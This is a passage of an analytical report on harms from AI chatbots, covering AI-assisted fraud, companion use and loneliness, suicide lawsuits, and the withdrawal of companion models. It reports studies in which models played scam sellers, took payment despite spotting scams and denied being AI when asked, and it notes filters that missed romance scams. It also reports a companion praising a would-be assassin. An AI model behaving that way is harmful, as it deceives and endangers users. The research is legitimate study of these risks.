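Heiding and Lermen cite FBI figures showing that Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024. In Britain, individuals lose nearly £1.3 billion a year to payment fraud and scams, according to *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026). Neither figure separates out fraud that used AI.

Fraud trends don't settle the matter either. US consumer-agency data show that older people's reports of high-loss impersonation scams more than quadrupled between 2020 and 2024, but ChatGPT did not exist for much of that time. Victims also usually can't tell whether a machine wrote to them. In the WhatsApp trial, for example, nearly everyone who became suspicious of the AI decided that it was human.

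AI companies can see how offenders use their models. Heiding and Lermen cite a 2025 report in which OpenAI described disrupting more than 40 malicious networks, and a similar report from Anthropic. Such reports are good evidence that misuse happens, but they include only what a company detected and chose to publish. A rise in the number of banned accounts could mean more crime or better detection. The reports also omit offenders who used a competitor's model or ran one privately. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) adds that reports of AI-enabled crime rarely identify the model or describe how existing defences performed.

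Interviews with insiders give the most direct evidence of how fraudsters use AI. All 34 people whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed from late 2024 onwards said their operations used ChatGPT daily, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Charities and survivor networks helped find the interviewees, so the sample doesn't represent fraudsters in general. Estimating how common AI use is in fraud would require a representative sample of cases, with evidence from the offenders' devices about what they used.

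### Misuse of confidences by the provider

A chatbot provider can collect users' secrets without deceiving them about who receives them. *Chatting with Confidants or Corporations?* (2026) reports interviews with users of companion chatbots, who described sharing more as the companion felt closer. One user was more careful with ChatGPT, which seemed like a "very intelligent box". Another assumed that the provider kept a copy of everything.

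Self-disclosure by the chatbot, one of the relationship-seeking behaviours in the trial of warmth, may add to this. *Before Bringing It Up* (2026) cites a three-week study in which a chatbot that shared things about itself drew deeper disclosures from users.

Memory may have a similar effect. In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. The number of personal details they shared rose faster when the chatbot remembered earlier sessions, although the overall difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Participants did not report disclosing more, so asking users may not reveal the effect. Participants in all groups ended the week more accepting of sharing intimate information with AI.

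A provider can also learn things that users never told it. In a pilot with eight people, *Disclosure Begets Disclosure* (2026) found that a model inferred more new personal attributes about every participant when it had access to memories of past sessions. Chesterman argues in *AI companions are coming. Privacy rules are not ready* that privacy law concentrates on the data a company collects and gives too little attention to such inferences. For example, a system could infer that a user is lonely from her tone and the subjects she returns to, even if she never mentions it.

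If a companion app infers that a user is lonely and afraid of rejection, its provider could use this to suggest a local club, to sell advertising for a dating service, or to time a message that keeps her from leaving the app. It could also sell the information or pass it to a new owner, as in the sale of Character.AI's user data (discussed later). The user would have trouble telling these purposes apart, so Chesterman wants providers to disclose whether they have optimised a system for support or for advertising and retention. The studies show that providers could exploit confidences in these ways, but not how often they do.

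### Defences and downloadable models

Providers can train models to refuse. In Squire's simulation, Grok 4.7 refused all 120 times, but eight of the ten models played the seller in almost every conversation. Refusal counts can be misleading. Claude Opus 5.5 seldom refused, but in 88 of its 120 conversations it agreed that the buyer would pay nothing until delivery. In 133 conversations across all models, the seller recognised a possible scam and still took the money.

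Models have a harder time refusing requests that look innocent, such as a request to befriend someone. Gressel and colleagues told three leading models to play a human character and then repeatedly asked them whether they were AI, and none ever admitted it. A firm rule against denying being an AI would let targets find out simply by asking, at least with models that follow it.

Account monitoring has the same difficulty. The researchers ran three commercial content filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and none identified any of them correctly. Meta's filter had caught 98% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands for money. Romance-baiting conversations are mostly kind, and the demand for money may come later from a human, where the provider can't see it.

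Gressel and colleagues recommend looking for patterns across whole conversations, but false alarms are a problem when the crime is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is a scam, and a detector catches 90% of scams while wrongly flagging 1% of innocent conversations. It would flag about 111 innocent conversations for every scam it caught. Someone would then have to read the flagged conversations, intruding on the privacy of people who had done nothing wrong.

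Limits on data collection are more dependable against misuse by a provider, which cannot sell or leak data it never stored. They also reduce what a hacker can steal, though users lose some of the benefits of a chatbot's memory. Warning users before they send sensitive details can also help. In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use* (2026), eight of ten participants showed no sign of protecting such details in their tasks until a warning panel pointed them out.

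All these defences are weakest against freely downloadable models. No provider can monitor or ban someone who runs a model privately, and that person may have trained it not to refuse. Zhan and colleagues built all their data-collecting chatbots on downloadable models, two of which were small enough to run without a server. In Squire's simulation, some of the models that complied most readily as sellers were downloadable, and they invented names and phone numbers to reassure wary buyers.

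Safeguards on hosted models are useful, since the scam operations in the interviews relied on ChatGPT even though they had alternatives. But the defences that work against any model are outside the conversation with the model. One 85-year-old who clicked a link in Heiding and Lermen's study had recently escaped a real scam because his bank declined the payment. Heiding and Lermen also recommend systems that let recipients verify who sent a message.

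AI can also help the targets of fraud. *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection* (Powdthavee, 2026) compared language models with lay people as advisers to investors considering fraudulent schemes. The human advisers endorsed 13–14% of the schemes before any pressure from the investor, and the models endorsed none. The models were no less likely to warn of fraud when the investor already believed in the scheme. This protects only people who ask for advice before paying, and targets of romance-baiting may instead ask the scammer, whom they have come to trust as a friend.

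## Surveys, usage records and individual cases

More than a quarter of adults in a large survey across four English-speaking countries had recently used a chatbot for advice or company. Lonelier people use chatbots more, and in some studies, people who used them more felt slightly worse later. Lawsuits describe much more serious harm, including deaths, but in the best-known cases no court has ruled on whether a chatbot caused the death.

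### How many people use chatbots for company

Estimates of how many people use chatbots socially depend heavily on what a survey counts as social use. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. In *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, Hedrih (2026) reports that 26% to 30% of respondents had used a chatbot for social purposes in the four months before each survey. Social purposes included asking for advice on life decisions, so someone who once asked ChatGPT whether to leave a job could count. The average frequency of social use did not change significantly over the year.

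Teenagers report more use. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative survey by Robb and Mann in which about three-quarters of US teens had used an AI companion. There is less data on older people. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* (Chen, Yang and Chang, 2026) reports that 39% of 427 people aged 60 or over in Guangzhou used AI for company. The sample was not random, so it doesn't give a rate for the city's older people.

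| Measure | Population | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Have ever used an AI companion | US teenagers | About 75% |
| Use one at least a few times a month | US teenagers | More than 50% |
| Used a chatbot socially in the past four months | Adults in four English-speaking countries | 26–30% |
| Have significant emotional or social interactions with AI | US adult internet users | 27% |
| Show possible signs of heightened attachment in a given week | ChatGPT users | 0.15% |

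The 27% comes from the Elon University survey described earlier. The 0.15% is OpenAI's own estimate, from *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and is the only figure in the table that comes close to measuring dependence. Having tried a companion is very weak evidence that a teenager is attached to it.

Most people who use AI socially seem to choose a general-purpose assistant. In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) analysed data on 467 British and American adults who talk to AI for social purposes. When asked to name their AI companion, 75% named a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT or Gemini, 20% a dedicated companion app and 5% an AI built into a social platform. Participants spent an average of five and a half hours a week with their companion.

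### Studies that follow people over time

Repeated surveys give some evidence of whether loneliness or chatbot use came first, because researchers can check whether chatbot use in one survey predicts a change in loneliness by the next. In its simplest form the calculation is

later loneliness = *a* × earlier loneliness + *b* × earlier chatbot use

If *b* is positive, people who used chatbots more ended up lonelier than people who started out equally lonely but used them less. Researchers then swap the two variables to see whether loneliness predicts later use.

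Folk and Dunn found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and people who increased their use tended to feel more isolated four months after that. The second link appeared only for a single question about emotional isolation. On a broader measure of social connection, feeling disconnected still predicted more chatbot use, but chatbot use did not predict feeling more disconnected. Folk and Dunn call their analysis exploratory and urge caution.

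The researchers also asked about major life events, such as a breakup or a move, which might have explained both the loneliness and the chatbot use. These events did not predict more chatbot use. But a friendship that slowly fades wouldn't show up on a list of events, and it could easily cause both.

#### A year with Character.AI

Zhang and colleagues surveyed 1,182 adult users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Those who used it most intensively at the start were more likely to use it later for companionship and to confide in it, even after accounting for how much they already did so. Among the 331 who were still using chatbots, the number who described the relationship in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. These results support the idea that casual use can develop into emotional reliance. However, 108 of the 439 had stopped using chatbots.

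People who remained heavily involved reported lower wellbeing at the end, after the researchers adjusted for their wellbeing at the start. For each standard deviation of extra intensity, reduced in-person contact accounts for a drop in wellbeing of about 0.02 standard deviations, while the estimate for the remaining, unexplained link is 0.06. Both effects are small, and the unexplained one fell just short of statistical significance, which doesn't show that it is zero. These figures support a weaker conclusion than the paper's, which attributes the lower wellbeing mainly to spending less time with other people in person.

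The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain, because the researchers measured in-person contact only in the second survey, alongside wellbeing. Depression might have led someone to withdraw from friends and turn to the app during the year. The study also did not include people who had never used Character.AI, which matters because social contact was already declining. Research by Valeria Pfeifer, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, found that the number of words people spoke aloud each day fell by an average of 338 a year between 2005 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed.

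Another problem is that the study lost 63% of its original participants. Those who came back had started with lower wellbeing and had used the app less intensively than those who didn't. Zhang and colleagues corrected for this statistically, but no correction can fully account for differences that a survey didn't measure.

#### Support and social anxiety among students

*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* (Hu, 2026) surveyed 1,200 students at four Chinese colleges three times during one semester. The students rated how supported they felt by AI tools, using statements such as "When using AI chat tools, I feel cared for."

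Students who felt more supported in the second survey were less lonely in the third than otherwise similar classmates. Support that was one standard deviation higher was associated with loneliness about 0.9 points lower on a scale from 8 to 32. Support in the first survey had no clear link to loneliness in the second.

Across both intervals, perceived support also predicted more anxiety about social interaction. More anxious students were lonelier by the next survey. Average anxiety fell from 41 to 34 points between the first two surveys, so "more anxiety" means more than similar classmates had. For many students, anxiety may have fallen less rather than risen.

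Students who chat with an AI that never judges them may get less practice talking with people. Anxious students may also prefer the AI. Hu did not measure how much time students spent with others, so the study can't distinguish between these explanations. However, in an experiment by Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues, people who rehearsed a difficult conversation with AI were more likely to go on to have it.

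Hu's results deserve less weight than the sample size suggests. The study recruited whole classes but kept no record of who was in which class. Classmates tend to resemble each other, so 1,200 students may provide less information than 1,200 unrelated people, and the results may look more certain than they are. The depression figures are also hard to reconcile. Average scores in the second and third surveys were almost identical (12.39 and 12.45, with a similar spread), yet the reported share of students above the screening threshold rose from 55% to 73%.

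### Disagreement about who benefits

If companions helped isolated people most, restrictions would cost those people most. The evidence conflicts on this point.

In Guangzhou, people who used AI for company were less lonely than people who didn't, and the gap was widest among those with the fewest human ties. On a three-question loneliness scale that normally runs from 3 to 9, the gap was 1.6 points at the lower quartile of social connectedness and 0.7 at the upper quartile. *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* cites a large Japanese study that similarly found the strongest link between companion use and wellbeing among very lonely people.

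Hu found the reverse, with perceived AI support predicting less loneliness among students who had strong support from family and friends and making no clear difference for those without it. A more worrying Stanford study of Character.AI users found that people with small social networks who sought emotional support from companions had lower wellbeing (Stanford HAI, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*, 2026).

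These studies cover different ages, countries and products, and they measure different things. Part of the disagreement may come from treating all use as alike. Among the 168 companionship users in Guangzhou, each extra point on a measure of emotional dependence was associated with 0.75 points more loneliness, though different parts of that study could be used to defend or criticise these products. Sahandi and Banks found that people with closer bonds to their AI felt much more strongly that the relationship met their need for connection, but their general loneliness differed only slightly from other users'.

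### Why surveys and trials can disagree

Selection is the most basic problem, because people who choose a companion chatbot differ from people who don't. Suppose that 20 people in a group of 100 are lonely. Eight of those 20 use a companion chatbot, and so do eight of the other 80. Half of the 16 users are lonely, compared with 12 of the 84 non-users, or 14%, even though the chatbot has affected nobody. If two of the lonely users then stopped being lonely because of the chatbot, 38% of users would still be lonely, and a survey could wrongly suggest that the chatbot causes loneliness.

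In this example, loneliness leads to chatbot use, so a reader who concludes that chatbot use causes loneliness has the causation backwards. Surveying the same people repeatedly reduces this problem but does not remove it, because worsening loneliness can lead someone to use a chatbot before the next survey records the change.

Nearly all of these studies also rely on self-reports. Someone who feels low on the day of a survey may remember more evenings with the chatbot and rate their friendships more harshly, which creates a link between the two answers. Providers' records would measure use better, but they don't measure loneliness.

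The longer randomised trials mostly found no average change in loneliness, which only partly conflicts with Folk and Dunn's results. Folk and Dunn also found no significant effect of chatbot use on their broader measure of social connection, which is closer to the questionnaires in those trials. The remaining difference may come from the limits of trials described earlier, their short length and assigned use.

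Dunn, who was also senior author of the student trial in which a chatbot did no better than a journal, compares chatbots to potato chips. Chips are worth eating if you are starving and have nothing else, but they are a poor replacement for meals. This would explain why people feel better just after a chat but no better months later. This is only an analogy, and Dunn says nobody yet knows whether chatbots help severely lonely people.

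### Four cases and what the courts have decided

Surveys of this kind would miss rare disasters, which come to light through police, journalists and lawyers.

Jaswant Singh Chail's is the chatbot case that a court has examined most fully. On Christmas Day 2021, aged 19, he entered the grounds of Windsor Castle armed and intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He pleaded guilty, and in 2023 a judge sentenced him to nine years in custody. The court heard that he had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a Replika companion he called Sarai, which responded admiringly when he told it he was an assassin. The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, but found that he had had homicidal thoughts before he became psychotic. The record therefore establishes that the chatbot encouraged him, but leaves open whether he would have gone to Windsor without it.

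The evidence in the Belgian case is much thinner. In March 2023 the newspaper *La Libre* reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of conversations with Eliza, a chatbot on the app Chai. He was already deeply anxious about climate change. His widow said that he would still be alive without the chatbot, and the newspaper had seen messages between him and Eliza, but her account was never tested at trial.

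After 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III died in Florida in 2024, his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had drawn him into a harmful emotional and sexual relationship. The judge let most of the family's claims proceed and rejected the company's argument that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). At that stage, a US judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides whether the law would then allow a claim, so the ruling was legally important but is not evidence of what happened. In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, which leaves undecided whether the chatbots caused his death.

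Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in the spring of 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT became his "suicide coach" and systematically isolated him from the people close to him. OpenAI denies causing his death. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company argues that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he told the chatbot he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. All of these claims could be true at once, because a chatbot can repeatedly direct someone to seek help and still do harm in other messages.

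#### The cases against OpenAI

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, as Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports. The order, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), lists the Raine suit among them. Coordination lets one judge handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, but it does not decide who is right.

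By July there were about two dozen suits. According to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers expected 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases on 1 December. The Lebanese plaintiff, Charbel Habib, lost his 15-year-old son, Mathias. In KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths*, he describes philosophical conversations in which he believes ChatGPT convinced Mathias that someone of his character was bound to suffer.

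Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, point out that the eight complaints share lawyers and long identical passages, so they are weaker evidence than eight independent investigations would be.

In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI asks people to reserve judgment because first filings often leave out relevant circumstances. The company has an obvious interest in asking this, but it is right about first filings. The same caution applies to its own filings, since both sides in the Raine case can choose passages from a very long chat history.

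### What a single case can show

A case can reveal a mechanism that nobody had thought to test. Chail's messages show an AI companion agreeing with a user when agreement was dangerous. The complaints against OpenAI concern relationships that developed over many conversations, which a test using single messages would miss. Two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI reported that it had built a test set of difficult long conversations and estimated that its latest models behaved reliably in more than 95% of them. Engineers can fix a weakness like this without proof that it caused a death.

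Proving cause is much harder, because it requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. The World Health Organization estimates that about nine in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If 800 million ChatGPT users died by suicide at that rate, about 72,000 would die each year even if the product had no effect. Many of them would have talked to it in their last weeks, and some of their messages would be distressing.

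Providers can't take comfort from the same arithmetic. If ChatGPT raised the rate by 1%, about 720 more people would die each year, and a count of lawsuits would be unlikely to reveal it. A 1% reduction would be equally hard to see. Cases become public when a family finds the messages, suspects the chatbot and talks to a lawyer or a journalist, so counting those cases can't give a rate of harm.

Reports of lives saved need the same scrutiny. Maples and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used Replika, and about 3% said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. De Freitas notes this group was more likely to be depressed than the other users. He suggests that AI companions may be a lifeline for students in acute distress and deserve careful study.

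These students may well be right that Replika helped them, but suicidal thoughts often pass, and the survey had no comparison group to show how many students would have recovered without it. The survey also couldn't include anyone who had died, and people who deleted the app after bad experiences were less likely to take part. Neither the students' belief that Replika prevented deaths nor a widow's belief that Chai caused one is proof. Both are good reasons to investigate, and a rule that accounted for only one of them could do harm.

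### OpenAI's figures on distress

Providers can come closer to a rate because they hold the conversations. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that each week about 0.15% of active users have conversations containing "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". Platformer put ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 800 million at the time, which gives

0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

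| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number at 800 million users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

Some people show more than one sign, so adding up the rows would count them twice. The suicide figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts in general. By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users. If the rate stayed the same, the 1.2 million would have become 1.35 million.

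Secondary accounts sometimes change the unit. heise's *ChatGPT* applies the 0.15% to conversations and arrives at 1.2 million conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI's figure is for people, and one person in crisis may have many conversations in a week. Multiplying the weekly number by 52 would not give a yearly total either, because some people would be counted more than once.

OpenAI warns that its detection system produces false positives. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.10% of users are at risk, and that the system catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would then flag 0.15% of users. Of the 1.2 million people flagged, about 480,000 would be false alarms, and the system would miss another 80,000 who were at risk.

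OpenAI tested its new model on a set of difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. Automated graders judged 91% of the model's responses to comply with the company's standards, up from 77% for the previous version. Because OpenAI chose the conversations for their difficulty, the remaining 9% can't be read as the share of the 1.2 million people who received a bad answer. The standards themselves are also open to dispute, since clinicians who rated responses agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time.

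The 1.2 million figure is an estimate of how many people show signs of suicidal planning or intent in conversations with ChatGPT. Some were in crisis before they opened it, some may have felt worse because of it, and others may have called a friend afterward. OpenAI could learn more about how often ChatGPT helps or harms these users by introducing each new safeguard to a randomly chosen group first and comparing how often signs of crisis return in that group and among other users.

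## What happens when a companion is changed or withdrawn

Providers often alter or withdraw a companion for all its users at once, which gives researchers a natural experiment. These events are the best available evidence on the harm done by correcting a design late, the second half of the Collingridge dilemma. In the largest comparison so far, anxious, stressed and suicidal language on Reddit rose modestly after such changes, and rose more when users lost something their relationship with the companion depended on.

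### Replika, GPT-4o and Character.AI's ban for minors

In February 2023, Replika's companions stopped taking part in erotic role-play, and the company gave users no warning. It was under regulatory pressure and worried about children's exposure to such role-play. Users could still talk to their companions, but many felt they were talking to someone else. *AI Gossip* (2025) quotes a user who compared the experience to being in love with a partner who "got a damn lobotomy". After an outcry, the company restored some of the erotic features for paying users.

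*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) studies the change as a natural experiment and attributes the grief to "identity discontinuity", the sense that a companion is no longer the same individual. According to *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026), the share of posts about mental health on Replika's Reddit forum rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%, which is still only about one post in 150.

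Changing or withdrawing a general-purpose assistant can provoke the same reaction. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed users' access to GPT-4o, an older model that many found warmer. One Japanese user quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) "cried all morning". Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying customers, but only temporarily. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports that in early 2026 OpenAI announced that it would end access through its developer interface that February.

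In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest over GPT-4o and found signs of personal attachment to the model in 27% of them. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o or resented losing the choice to use it. The posts came from people who were protesting, so the 27% doesn't show how many ChatGPT users were attached.

Character.AI gave more warning. On 29 October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for users under 18 from 24 November, and it limited them to two hours a day until then. The company called these "extraordinary steps", according to Giella, in *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. In a complaint, the Kentucky Attorney General objects that the change was not a complete ban and that the company had no effective way to keep out children under 13. *Disrupted Companionship*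 (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which some users found the loss of access highly distressing, but this doesn't show whether those teenagers were better or worse off six months later.

### Thirty disruptions on 19 platforms

Do and colleagues looked for every type of event in which a platform interrupted its users' relationships with an AI, and found 30 such events between February 2023 and May 2026. In 11 of them, a companion, a model or a whole service disappeared. Seven reduced how much people could talk or how much of their history they could see, and five narrowed what they could talk about. Four changed the underlying model, two removed one way of reaching the companion, such as an iPhone app, and in one, Replika removed a feature.

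Half of the 30 events had a safety or regulatory reason. Not all of these were attempts to protect users, because the category includes Character.AI's removal of characters after copyright claims and changes that app stores demanded. Eleven events had commercial reasons. For example, the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, shut down after a funding round collapsed. Five came from ordinary product development, and one event counts under two reasons.

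The list probably overstates how badly users take changes in general, because Do and colleagues included an event only if users lost access completely or there was a record of users objecting to it.

#### How an interrupted time series works

The researchers found a clear start date and enough discussion on Reddit for 19 of the events. They collected 7.1 million posts and comments from 44 forums, covering the period from 90 days before each event to 14 days after. Software then classified each one for signs of anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, and scored the emotional tone of words associated with grief.

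An interrupted time series uses the days before an event to predict what would have happened without it. Suppose the share of anxious posts in a forum rises steadily from 4.0% to 4.9% over 90 days. The trend predicts about 4.9% for the next day as well. If the provider changes the companion that day and the share is 5.4%, the jump is about half a percentage point. In simplified form, the model is

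expected level = baseline + trend + outside influences + jump + change in trend

The last two terms apply only after the event. To estimate the outside influences, Do and colleagues tracked three forums unrelated to companions, on films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. If distress also rose on the mental health forum on the same day, perhaps because of terrible news, the model could attribute part of the jump to outside influences.

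#### Size of the reaction

| Type of language | Immediate change for an average event | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Anxiety | +10.1% | +0.3% to +21% |
| Stress | +5.8% | +0.2% to +12% |
| Suicidal expression | +11.5% | −1% to +25% |
| Emotional intensity of grief words | +0.23 standard deviations | −0.13 to +0.58 |

The first three rows show changes in odds, which are nearly the same as changes in the share of posts when the language is uncommon. If 2% of posts had shown suicidal thoughts beforehand, an 11.5% increase in odds would raise that to about 2.2%. The ranges for suicidal expression and grief include zero. The researchers kept both results because their method indicated that an increase was much more likely than a decrease, but the size of each increase is very uncertain. Depression and loneliness showed no clear change on average. Stress began to ease within the two weeks.

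These increases are far smaller than the fivefold one on Replika's forum. The measures differ, and the average also includes milder events.

#### Four risk factors

Do and colleagues rated every event as high or low on four factors that a provider could assess before making a change. The last column compares the immediate reaction to high-risk and low-risk events.

| Risk factor | High risk means that | High-risk events | Difference in immediate reaction |
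|---|---|---|---|
| Relational discontinuity | Users lose something that sustained the relationship | 22 of 30 | Suicidal expression +46%, loneliness +35%, stress +12%, depression +10% |
| Lack of transition support | Users get no practical help, such as data export or a refund | 22 of 30 | Loneliness +49%, depression +8% |
| Poor communication | Users get no adequate explanation beforehand | 20 of 30 | None clear |
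| Vulnerable users | The change directly affects children or people with health problems | 9 of 30 | None clear |

The technical size of a change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on users. Moving an app from the phone to the web is a nuisance, but a new content filter can end a user's romance with a companion. All five restrictions on what users could talk about had a safety or regulatory reason, but each removed something that sustained relationships. None came with adequate notice, and only one came with practical help.

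With just 19 events, the comparisons between high and low risk are rough. The 49% figure for loneliness could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 108%. Companies that offer help may differ in other ways from companies that don't. The gap in loneliness closed by almost 4% a day and would disappear in about ten days at that rate. The lack of a difference for children and for poor communication may only mean that the study had too few events to detect one.

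### What Reddit language can and cannot show

Reddit posts have some advantages over surveys. People wrote them at the time, so the results don't depend on memory, and no researcher prompted them. A slow trend such as growing loneliness also can't easily explain a sudden change that appears on the day of an announcement and is repeated across many platforms.

But the researchers measured forums rather than individuals. If contented users stay silent after an update while upset ones log in to complain, the share of distressed posts rises even though nobody's mental health has changed. The software also relies on words and short phrases, so someone who writes that a company killed her companion might trigger the classifier for suicidal language without being in any danger. None of the measures is a diagnosis, and people who post in these forums are probably more attached to their companions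 than most users are.

Two weeks is also too short to tell a brief shock from lasting harm. The study could not detect the benefits of a safety measure either, because if a restriction stopped a chatbot from encouraging a teenager to hurt himself, nothing about it would appear on Reddit.

### Notice and practical help

The most direct evidence on the effect of advance notice comes from a small experiment, *No Time to Say Goodbye* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026). Its 26 participants interacted with an AI companion that then either vanished without warning or ended after advance notice. Those who had notice felt less loss, with the clearest difference in sadness. Notice reduced the sense of loss by about 1.55 standard deviations among people who felt a strong bond with the companion, compared with 0.81 among the rest.

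These effects are very large, but an experiment with 26 people can easily exaggerate them, and the participants had not spent months with the companion. Kim and colleagues also report that giving notice did no commercial harm, but a study this small would have detected only a large loss of customers.

Giving users advance notice is little burden, so this evidence is enough to justify it for most changes. But notice can do harm when it delays fixing a dangerous design. A provider that finds its chatbot encouraging self-harm should fix it that day and explain the change at once, instead of leaving users exposed for a month. Character.AI's approach to minors offers a compromise for less urgent risks, since the daily limit reduced their use before the chats ended.

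Companies also need to use judgement when they offer users practical help. Inflection let users of its assistant Pi export their conversations when it shifted its focus to business customers, and Moxie's maker released software intended to keep the robot's basic functions working. Keeping an old version available makes sense when the reason for a change is commercial, but not when the old version is itself the hazard. Even an exported chat history can help users recreate a harmful companion elsewhere. After the companion app Soulmate closed in 2023 with about a week's notice, many of the 58 users in one study tried to recreate their companion on another platform.

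A clear ending may sometimes be kinder than a partial one. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, describe users in suspended grief because the companion still answered but no longer seemed the same. Friends who mocked the loss made it harder to bear. Poonsiriwong and colleagues propose that companions help people finish the relationship, for example by suggesting an ending once a shy user has begun to contact friends. This is hard to reconcile with the advice from Do and colleagues to preserve continuity where possible. Which approach is better probably depends on whether the relationship was helping the user.

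When a safety measure restricts an existing companion, providers should at least give users an explanation, a way to save their conversations and a route to human support. Providers can prepare all three before they know what they will have to change.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the dispute over chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, citing legal (see the lawsuits in the previous section), regulatory and operational difficulties. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company told users that the service would continue for now but would close if no suitable buyer appeared. It linked to instructions for exporting data and deleting accounts, and to sources of support. By the standards of Do and colleagues, this was better preparation than most companion users get.

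The main dispute over Character.AI's asset sale was about who would receive users' conversations. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026), the sale covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Character.AI had stopped open-ended chat for minors a year earlier, but it still held their records.

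A coalition of 42 attorneys general opposed the sale. *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the chats included sexual exchanges and talk of suicide with "therapist" characters, and came with users' IP addresses and, for some users, risk scores. The states pointed to a privacy policy that said the company did not sell personal information for money. They also objected that the proposed buyer, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, would not have to follow that policy or honour requests to delete data. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer's opening bid of $10 million depended on a court order transferring the chats without users' further consent.

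Smirks and Pangs won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) denies that this is a sale to a data buyer, saying the chats are being transferred so that people can keep their characters and histories. The accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. The buyer has promised to maintain high privacy standards, but a promise in a press release is weaker than a condition in a court order. The court will consider the sale on 7 and 8 December.

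Both sides have a point. Deleting all the records would end relationships that some adults value, while transferring them all would give strangers the confessions of people who left the app long ago. Asking users for consent when they next log in would largely resolve this conflict. Those who wanted to keep their companion could agree, and the company could delete the accounts that nobody reopened. The buyer would then get fewer records and might pay less for them.

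### Whether distress is a reason to intervene sooner

People who want early rules can cite users' grief over a changed companion as evidence that letting the attachment form was the mistake. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* lists vulnerability to a product's withdrawal among the possible harms of these systems, along with the lack of any natural end to the relationship. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher who considers the attachment to GPT-4o a safety concern in itself, because a model that is good at pleasing people can lead them to oppose its retirement. Replika's partial retreat shows that such opposition can work.

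The argument is right about timing. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, distress at separation grew from week to week, so each month of delay probably makes a later correction more painful. Good notice and support make it less painful. If they halved the harm of late correction in the earlier worked example from 20 to 10, the threshold for acting now would rise from 17% to 20%.

Distress at separation is a normal part of any bond, so it doesn't show that a companion was harmful. To find out whether it was, researchers would have to follow users for months after a withdrawal and compare them with similar people who kept their companion. A provider could make this comparison possible by applying a non-urgent restriction to different users at randomly chosen times.

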